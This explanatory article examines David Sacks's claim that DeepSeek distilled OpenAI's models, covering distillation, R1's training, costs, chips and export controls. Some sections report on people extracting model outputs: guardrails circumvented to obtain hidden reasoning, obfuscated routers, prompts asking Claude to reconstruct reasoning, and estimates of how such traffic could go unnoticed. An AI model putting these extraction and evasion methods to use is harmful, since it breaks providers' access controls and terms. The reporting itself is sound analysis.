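# David Sacks on DeepSeek and the claim that it distilled OpenAI's models

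## What Sacks said about DeepSeek in January 2025

On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, claimed on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the models of its American rival OpenAI to train its own. He was referring to distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, best known for ChatGPT, forbids its customers to do this to build competing products. People debating the claim since then have often conflated three questions: whether DeepSeek did it, whether it was wrongful, and what the US government should do about it. Sacks mainly addressed the first that week.

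Sacks, a technology investor and former chief operating officer of PayPal, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He is one of the four hosts of the podcast *All-In*, where he also discussed the evidence against DeepSeek. Trump announced his appointment to the newly created White House post on 5 December 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that he would be a "special government employee", working at most 130 days a year. He did not have to sell or disclose his investments, but he had to stay out of matters that could affect them. He had been in office for eight days when he made the claim about DeepSeek. Reuters reported that he left the post in March 2026 to co-chair Trump's council of science advisers. That October, Trump named his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, as the new AI czar, Duster (2026) reported in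 *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These numbers are also called weights, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) links to V3's weights, which anyone can download. Such a model is "open-weight", though Sacks and many journalists call it "open source". On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek published a paper on a second model, R1. GBH (2025) traced the panic that followed to that paper.

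R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. DeepSeek made it by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for V3, which had been trained only to predict text. The natural comparison was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. DeepSeek said R1 rivalled the leading American products and had cost far less to build. On Monday 27 January, investors sold technology shares so heavily that the chipmaker Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a figure given in Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025).

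### How distillation works

Distillation uses a model that already performs well, called the teacher, to improve a second model, called the student. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores each answer with its question. If the teacher is a closed model such as o1, the questions go through its API, the paid interface that programs use to exchange text with the model. Training then adjusts the student's weights in small steps, making it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. With enough question-answer pairs, the student's answers to new questions also come to resemble the teacher's.

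What training pushes down is a single number, the loss. For one question and one answer it is:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

*L* is the loss, *θ* is the student's weights, and *x* is the question. The teacher's answer consists of *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, written *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and *t* is a token's position in the answer. *p*_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the token *y*ₜ given the question and the tokens before it, and log is the natural logarithm. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one assigned 0.9 adds about 0.1. Developers also use this formula to train models on answers that people have written. Generating the answers with another model, as in distillation, is cheaper and can produce millions of examples.

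Distillation predates chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to compress a cumbersome model into a small one. They had full access to the teacher, so they could train the student on all the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers, which they called soft targets. For example, a teacher might complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with probabilities of 95% for "Canberra", 4% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana". A student that sees only "Canberra" learns the right answer, while one that sees the probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is a much more sensible mistake than "banana". According to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), the paper's main observation is that even very small probabilities contain a good deal of what the teacher has learned. Hinton and his colleagues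 divided the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities count for more in training.

An API customer has less to work with. The API returns mostly text, one of the many answers the teacher might have given, and the probabilities behind it stay on the seller's computers. The customer can partly make up for this by collecting many answers. OpenAI also withheld o1's chain of thought, although Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, noted that o1's visible step-by-step answers might be enough to help train a rival.

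Distillation is common. Companies use it to make models small enough to run on a phone, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's output and gave them away. The dispute is over whose model served as the teacher, and whether anyone at DeepSeek collected that model's answers on purpose.

Two other things are easy to confuse with distillation. The first is incidental training on published output. People post chatbot answers on the web, other companies' programs gather those pages as training data, and a new model picks up some of the older model's text although nobody set out to collect it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. On that account, nobody at DeepSeek needed to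 send questions to OpenAI's models.

Distilling a model is different from copying its weights. Anyone who downloads V3's weights has V3 itself and can run it without any training. OpenAI kept o1's weights private, so copying them would have required a break-in or a leak. Distillation doesn't give the student model's developer the original model's weights. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Hill that distillation does not expose a model's inner workings, and the company told Spectrum News (2025) that it is not a security breach. So even if everything Sacks alleged is true, DeepSeek did not obtain a copy of o1.

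### The X post and the Fox News interview

Sacks's first public comment, on the day of the market fall, did not mention distillation. He wrote on X that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind "the Biden EO", President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order that required some AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. As quoted by Quartz, Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added that he was confident in the United States, "but we can't be complacent". His point about China was weak because China had recently adopted its own extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Sacks also did not explain how having to report test results had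 slowed American companies.

Sacks made the claim about OpenAI the next day, on the Fox News programme *The Story*. He first discussed the AI race, estimating how many months America was ahead, and credited DeepSeek with finding new ways to make models efficient. He was then asked whether DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property. His answer began "Well, it's possible," according to the transcription in The Nightly's *Trump's crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek's shock rise*.

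He then immediately explained distillation, in the passage that 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* quotes at greatest length. A "student model asks the parent model a lot of questions", he said, much as a human would learn, except that an AI can ask millions of them. The student can then "mimic the reasoning process" of the parent and "suck the knowledge" out of it. This is a fair simplification for television, but it leaves out the people who choose the questions and run the training, and any charge of wrongdoing would have to be about their conduct. The phrase "mimic the reasoning process" also implies that o1's customers received its full reasoning, which OpenAI was hiding.

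Sacks then turned to DeepSeek. He said there was "substantial evidence" that it had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", and he did not think OpenAI was "very happy about this". He predicted that over the next few months the leading American companies would be "taking steps to try and prevent distillation", and that this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models", as Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported.

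Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he called it "possible" that this amounted to theft of intellectual property. Anyone who quotes the interview as a White House finding of theft is wrongly applying his words about the evidence for distillation to the claim of theft. His remarks on distillation did not say what the government should do. The closest he came was his forecast, which was about measures that companies would take for themselves.

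Sacks did not say what the evidence was. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) noted that he spoke "without detailing the evidence", and Associated Press' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT?* (2025) found that neither he nor OpenAI had disclosed anything specific. It is also unclear whose evidence he meant. Nolan reported Sacks as saying that OpenAI had the evidence, but the remarks quoted in the news reports do not specify who had it. He may have seen or heard something in his White House job that did not come from OpenAI. But if OpenAI was his source, his remark does not corroborate the company's own statements that week. Bicheno (2025), in *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, called Sacks, who was both a technology investor and a government adviser, "a far from neutral source".

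### How OpenAI and Microsoft responded

OpenAI gave the press two different statements. In the first, which Fox News printed as the company's reply to Sacks, a spokesperson said that "PRC [People's Republic of China] based companies—and others" were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading US AI companies". The rest of the statement covered OpenAI's countermeasures, such as care over which capabilities to include in released models, and the need to work closely with the US government. The spokesperson did not mention DeepSeek, and so did not confirm Sacks's claim about it.

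OpenAI issued a second statement on Wednesday 29 January, this time naming DeepSeek. An earlier version of The Guardian's *OpenAI 'reviewing' allegations that its AI models were used to make DeepSeek* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not referred to DeepSeek directly; about three hours later the newspaper had the new wording. In the full text, carried by Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI again began with China in general, saying that "groups in the PRC" were "actively working" to replicate advanced American models by methods "including what's known as distillation". It then said it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would "share information as we know more".

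This is much weaker than "substantial evidence", because OpenAI was still reviewing indications that DeepSeek *may* have distilled its models. OpenAI went a little further with the *Financial Times*, saying that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was behind it, according to the summary in Report.az's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). When Nolan asked for details of the evidence, OpenAI declined to give any.

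The word "inappropriately" refers to OpenAI's terms of use. Axios explained that developers may use the outputs of OpenAI's models to improve their own applications, but the terms forbid using those outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek may have breached these terms, and whether that counts as theft is a separate dispute.

Bloomberg published the most concrete account that week, citing unnamed sources. It reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained output from OpenAI's technology without authorisation. The sources said that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. The sources said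 the activity could violate OpenAI's terms of service, or could mean that the group had acted to get around limits on how much data a customer may draw.

The timing fits the suspicion, since OpenAI previewed o1 in September, DeepSeek released V3 in December, and R1 followed in January. But the account covers only the first half of distillation, which is collecting answers. Microsoft could not have seen from its side of the API what the individuals did with the data afterwards, or whether any of it went into V3 or R1. The link to DeepSeek was also a belief about who "may" have been behind the accounts. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to identify accounts used in attempts to distill its models and had cut off their access, but it did not name the account holders.

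Microsoft declined to comment. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer reporters' questions. The Associated Press noted that Wednesday's questions came at the start of the Lunar New Year holiday. The public had only an accusation from a White House official, a cautious statement from OpenAI, which stood to gain from the accusation, and an anonymous account of suspicious API traffic. Nolan added that OpenAI could find it hard to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

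## Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

Three days after the Fox News interview, on the *All-In* episode of 31 January 2025, Sacks discussed the case against DeepSeek at greater length and with more doubt. He said that distillation was an "open secret" and that V3 had identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight trials. But he saw two possible explanations for those results: DeepSeek might have innocently picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web, or it might have deliberately gathered them from OpenAI. Nothing known at the time could prove which. He also credited DeepSeek's team with its own innovations.

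Copying accounts for DeepSeek's success only if DeepSeek's models were trained on text generated by OpenAI's models, DeepSeek collected that text deliberately, and the text explains a material part of R1's ability. The test Sacks cited is good evidence only that V3 was trained on such text.

### The model that called itself GPT-4

The five-in-eight figure comes from informal tests of V3. According to the LessWrong forum post *DeekSeek v3 The Six Million Dollar Model*, Riley Goodside asked various models which version they were, and V3 answered correctly. Lucas Beyer then repeated the test on V3 eight times, and five of the answers gave its name as GPT-4, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT.

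V3 misnamed itself in five of eight trials, which is enough to rule out a fluke. If it misnamed itself in only one answer in twenty, five or more misnamings would occur in about one of every 65,000 sets of eight trials. Eight trials are too few to measure the rate precisely, though, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%. More trials would narrow that range but would not show where V3 picked up the name.

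*Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) noted that developers struggled to filter AI-written text out of their training data, which makes it plausible that DeepSeek trained on ChatGPT's output by accident. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, argued that models trained on this output accidentally "would not necessarily" produce text resembling OpenAI's customised messages, which is a reason to suspect deliberate collection.

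That argument is about relative likelihood, so it can only shift the odds that the collection was deliberate. Nobody has measured how much more likely a model is to misname itself after deliberate collection than after incidental training. If it were twice as likely, someone who had put the chance of deliberate collection at 20% should raise it to 33%.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges OpenAI-generated answers on web pages. It also states that DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data in the last phase of that training. This statement covers only the base model. DeepSeek later trained V3, the chatbot that Beyer tested, on selected questions and answers as well. Developers usually teach a model its name at that stage.

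### How DeepSeek trained R1

Sacks also said the origin of the 800,000 samples used to train R1 was unclear. DeepSeek's paper does give an origin for most of them and describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without them.

R1-Zero started from V3-Base and learned by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked the final answers, by comparing them with a reference answer in mathematics or by running test cases in programming, and gave each attempt a reward *r*. DeepSeek's algorithm then scored each attempt against the others:

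$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

*A*ᵢ, called the advantage, is the score of attempt *i*, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose four of sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The model learns from its own text, so this stage doesn't need a teacher's answers to imitate.

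During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four steps, calling the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Training step | Who wrote the training text, according to DeepSeek | AIME 2024 |
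|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | The model itself | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of examples | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and a language model | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | The model itself | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on 804,745 samples | Dev2 for about 600,000; the rest mainly from V3's training data and V3 itself | 78.1% |
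| R1 | Reinforcement learning | The model itself | 79.8% |

To make the 600,000 reasoning samples, DeepSeek had Dev2 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering. The paper's breakdown by subject gives slightly different totals, with 626,933 samples in mathematics, code, science and logic and 177,812 general ones, probably because it counts some of the software-engineering samples as code rather than as non-reasoning data.

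Sacks was therefore mostly wrong about the samples. The version of the paper available when he spoke already gave the split and named DeepSeek's own model as the source of the larger part. His doubt was more reasonable for the remaining 200,000, because DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for those. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that its older model V2.5 had written the non-reasoning answers and that people had checked them, but this leaves open how DeepSeek trained V2.5.

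Even if OpenAI's models had secretly written all 800,000 samples, the samples could not explain R1-Zero's score of 77.9% on AIME, because R1-Zero was not trained on them. Fine-tuning on the samples raised the AIME score only from 74.0% to 78.1%. It helped more with practical programming, raising the score on the Aider-Polyglot benchmark from 25.6% to 44.8%.

Text from OpenAI's models could still have helped through V3-Base. Reinforcement learning can reward a good solution only if the model sometimes finds it, and DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in V3-Base's training data helped it produce plausible solutions. Some of that material may have come from ChatGPT. It is very unlikely to have come from o1, because DeepSeek says V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, and OpenAI first previewed o1 that September.

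To rule out o1 output in the training data, DeepSeek also ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard chat version of the same model and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. So a model can learn to reason better without o1's text. But 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the experiment cannot show how well R1-Zero would have done if DeepSeek had removed every ChatGPT answer from V3-Base's training data.

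### What copying o1 would have taken

R1's training samples average 5,355 tokens each and contain long chains of thought, with false starts and corrections, of the kind OpenAI hid from o1's customers. Training on o1's visible answers could have taught a model to write good solutions, but those answers left out the long reasoning behind them. To copy that reasoning, DeepSeek would have had to trick o1 into outputting it or get a model to reconstruct it afterwards.

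The *All-In* panel raised a different objection: copying o1 would have needed too many calls to go unnoticed. A rough estimate suggests otherwise. Assume one call for each of the 804,745 samples, answers as long as the samples in R1's training set, and OpenAI's list price for o1 at the time, $60 per million output tokens:

$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \times \frac{\$60}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$259{,}000$$

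OpenAI also charged for the reasoning tokens it hid from the buyer. The questions would have added only a few thousand dollars. Collecting four answers to each question and keeping the best would have raised the bill to about $1 million, which a company training a model of this size could still afford.

The traffic would also have been modest. Over 90 days, 804,745 calls come to about 8,900 a day. Split among 50 accounts, that is roughly one call every eight minutes from each. A busy commercial customer could easily exceed that rate. Repetitive questions or shared payment details might still have given the accounts away. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Microsoft's researchers did notice a large extraction in the autumn of 2024.

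DeepSeek could also have used OpenAI's models more cheaply, by having them supply reference answers or grade attempts for the roughly 80,000 reasoning questions in its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's model would then never have trained on text written by OpenAI's models, and nothing in its style would reveal the help. DeepSeek describes no such use of OpenAI's models in training R1.

DeepSeek wrote that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China, so it took o1's main benchmark scores from OpenAI's reports. But it used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as judges in its evaluations, so it had access to some OpenAI models. The revised paper also includes safety tests in which o1 answered DeepSeek's own questions. Some DeepSeek traffic on OpenAI's systems may therefore have been ordinary testing.

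### What has come out since

The House of Representatives' select committee on China published a report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, and leading American AI companies had told the committee they had "high confidence" that it had. CyberScoop reported that industry leaders also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts.

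OpenAI gave the committee its most specific account yet. CTech quoted the company as saying that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". If true, this resolves the difficulty about o1's hidden reasoning, because the employees were trying to get the text that OpenAI withheld. OpenAI presented the extraction as a finding, but it said only that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, leaving readers to infer that DeepSeek trained on them. OpenAI also pointed to similarities between R1's reasoning and that of its own models. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, because training on ChatGPT text gathered from the web could produce some of the same habits.

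OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses, Claims Journal (2025) reported. DeepSeek has acknowledged using GPT models as judges, which could explain some of this. Using them to grade answers when choosing training data would be more serious, and would contradict the paper, in which V3 does that grading.

The committee's two parties announced the same report in different terms. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material. The Democratic members' version, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said only that this was likely, which is closer to the report's own "highly likely". The evidence was testimony from DeepSeek's competitors,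 the only people able to see the traffic.

DeepSeek answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the company had told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method, he thought it was probably good enough without them.

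The replications are evidence about whether DeepSeek needed OpenAI's reasoning, but they cannot show whether it used any. As reported, DeepSeek's denial covers copied reasoning examples but not ordinary answers or grading. Outsiders also cannot check the denial against the data. In the paper, DeepSeek promises to release its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, but "xxx" appears where the address should be. DeepSeek says it gave the data to reviewers as an attachment. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a later critique that listed opaque disclosure of training data among the study's faults.

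On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo with new allegations. Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been reaching OpenAI's models through "obfuscated third-party routers". These are services that pass on a customer's requests and so hide where they come from. The memo also alleged that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

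These allegations mostly concern models after R1. Bloomberg's account of the memo, summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, described an effort to train "the next generation" of R1. If DeepSeek disguised its access to help build a successor, it is more believable that it did something similar in 2024, but this is not evidence of what went into R1.

Some later accounts have left out this uncertainty. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, stated that OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed in early 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. OpenAI had said it was reviewing indications, and Microsoft had declined to comment. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee as fact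 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". Mahmood cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, which need not have come from OpenAI.

Anthropic, another American developer, reported similar conduct less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is one way to get reasoning from a model that hides its chain of thought. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through data attached to the requests.

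Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that OpenAI's disclosure corroborates this pattern. The two companies were monitoring different systems, so their accounts lend each other some support. However, both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's traffic. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had become training samples, they would be less than a fifth of the number used for R1, and they would be evidence about the use of Claude, not of OpenAI's models.

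### How well each premise holds up

DeepSeek's models were almost certainly trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concedes that V3-Base's training data contained such text, and V3's tendency to identify itself as GPT-4 is consistent with that.

DeepSeek employees probably collected OpenAI's outputs on purpose as well. OpenAI has described how they did it, and Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's conduct with Claude makes the charge more credible. The main weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI has released no account records that an independent examiner could check. It is less certain that any of the outputs went into R1, since DeepSeek denies copying reasoning examples and nobody has publicly matched a training sample to an OpenAI answer.

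The evidence does not support the claim that deliberately collected OpenAI outputs explain a significant part of R1's reasoning ability. R1-Zero reached most of R1's mathematical performance through trial and error, and other laboratories have succeeded with the same approach. Copied answers could still have saved DeepSeek time or improved R1's writing and programming. Measuring these effects would require R1's training data and a second model trained without the suspect samples.

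## What Sacks and the All-In hosts concluded about chips and China

If copied answers do not explain R1's reasoning ability, DeepSeek must have built most of it with its own engineers and chips. Commentators had compared DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. On the 31 January episode, Sacks objected that the two figures measured different things, because the $6 million covered only a final training run.

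### What the $6 million paid for

Sacks was right, and DeepSeek had already said the same. In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.58 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and noted that this left out earlier research and experiments. Bank of America nevertheless called the claim "misleading" for omitting those costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

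The figure is plausible for what it does cover. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips, and this rate is around 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run. The weak point in this calculation is the token count, which outsiders cannot verify.

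A fair comparison sets the cost of one training run against that of another, or one company's hardware costs against another's. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days before the episode, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, gave the best-known estimate for DeepSeek's hardware, putting the servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek did not give a figure for R1's own training until September 2025, when the *Nature* version of its paper came out.

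| What the money paid for | DeepSeek | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of a general model | $5.58 million (V3) | A few tens of millions of dollars (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Amodei) |
| Turning the base model into a reasoning model | $294,000 (R1) | No published figure for o1 |
| Servers for the whole company | About $1.6 billion, shared with its parent fund (Patel and colleagues) | Perhaps two to three times as many chips (Amodei's guess) |

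If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. Amodei thought even a larger saving would have been unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind the best American models by another factor of two. A model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. These ratios are rough because Amodei would not give Anthropic's exact figure, and he had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor.

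The $294,000 is also a partial cost, because it excludes the training of V3-Base. It assumes the same rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek attributed $202,000 to R1-Zero, $10,000 to making the fine-tuning samples and $82,000 to R1 itself. Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of leaving R1's computing needs out of the original paper to hide how many chips it owned. The later total of 147,000 chip-hours is small enough to weaken that suspicion.

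### The estimate of 50,000 chips

Sacks cited an estimate from SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth more than $1 billion: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives the same breakdown and adds 10,000 older A100s, which High-Flyer had bought before any restrictions. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, probably confusing the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

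The difference matters because the chips vary widely in performance. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for China to comply with successive versions of the American export rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The H20 is much slower at the arithmetic used in training, performing about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second compared with 989 trillion for the H100. On that measure, 30,000 H20s equal about 4,500 H100s, and the whole Hopper fleet equals about 24,500 H100s. High-Flyer also used some of the chips for trading, and DeepSeek needed others to serve its users. V3's final training run used 2,048 H800s.

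Sacks added that owning these chips need not have been illegal. This fits about 40,000 of the 50,000, since Washington allowed H800 sales to China until October 2023 and H20 sales were still legal when he spoke. The exception is the H100, which the United States had restricted since its release. Amodei concluded that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone "must have" smuggled them, and heise online described them as grey-market chips. But DeepSeek could also have rented them. Patel and colleagues wrote that it had "access to" the chips and that they were in several places, and Chinese companies could then legally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

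### How far ahead the United States was

Sacks estimated that the United States led China by three to six months. OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a gap of a little over four months, which is within that range. The gap from the full release of o1 on 5 December was only six and a half weeks.

But Sacks also remarked that OpenAI had been training o1 nine or ten months earlier, which would be around April 2024. DeepSeek could not have started on R1 before it had V3-Base, and Amodei dated V3's training to November and December. Measured by training dates, the gap was therefore more like seven to nine months. The gap between releases was shorter because OpenAI held o1 back for months of testing and further work, while DeepSeek published R1 almost as soon as it was ready. Release dates show how long customers waited for a Chinese equivalent,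 but they understate how far ahead OpenAI's researchers were.

Measurements from late 2026 compare publicly available models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Sacks's range still roughly describes the gap between public models nearly two years later.

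People also disagree about how much such a lead is worth. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, host Sebastian Mallaby argued that a lead of three to six months matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use in its economy and armed forces. His guest Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, replied that no advantage in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, and that the controls were a way to gain such a lead.

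### What the other hosts said about export controls

Sacks left the episode before the others discussed export controls, so none of the views in that part are his. The speakers were his co-hosts, including the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg, and a guest, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick.

Palihapitiya suspected that restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. He said the city had about 100 data centres with a combined 876 megawatts of power, which looked far too little for the chips Nvidia was selling there. The arithmetic supports his point about power. Nvidia booked about $7.7 billion of revenue to Singapore in the quarter that ended in October 2024, which at $30,000 a chip is about 257,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, that one quarter's chips would need 360 megawatts, or two-fifths of the city's capacity.

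Nvidia agreed that the chips were not in Singapore. It said in its filings that it assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer, and that shipments to Singapore were insignificant. The gap between sales and electricity doesn't by itself show smuggling, because a multinational that pays through a Singapore office and puts its servers in Malaysia or the United States would produce the same gap. Palihapitiya's suspicion has since gained some support. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

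Friedberg objected that controls push China to build its own chips. There are signs of this at DeepSeek. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues found that it had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. By October 2026 SemiAnalysis was analysing DeepSeek's software support for them under the headline *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. But China was funding a domestic chip industry long before the controls, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the planned H200 sales alone might match everything China could make in a year. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei but did not enable it to supply them all.

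Palihapitiya also thought that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made much the same argument two days before the episode. DeepSeek's engineering offers some support for this view. Its programmers coped with the H800's slow connections by setting aside part of each chip just to manage the traffic between chips. Amodei disagreed that the controls were the main cause. He argued that DeepSeek had enough chips to be in roughly the same position as American laboratories, and that every laboratory wants to get more from each chip. Some of DeepSeek's techniques are useful even without a chip shortage. One from May 2024 cut the memory that V2 needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93%, which makes a model cheaper to run on any hardware.

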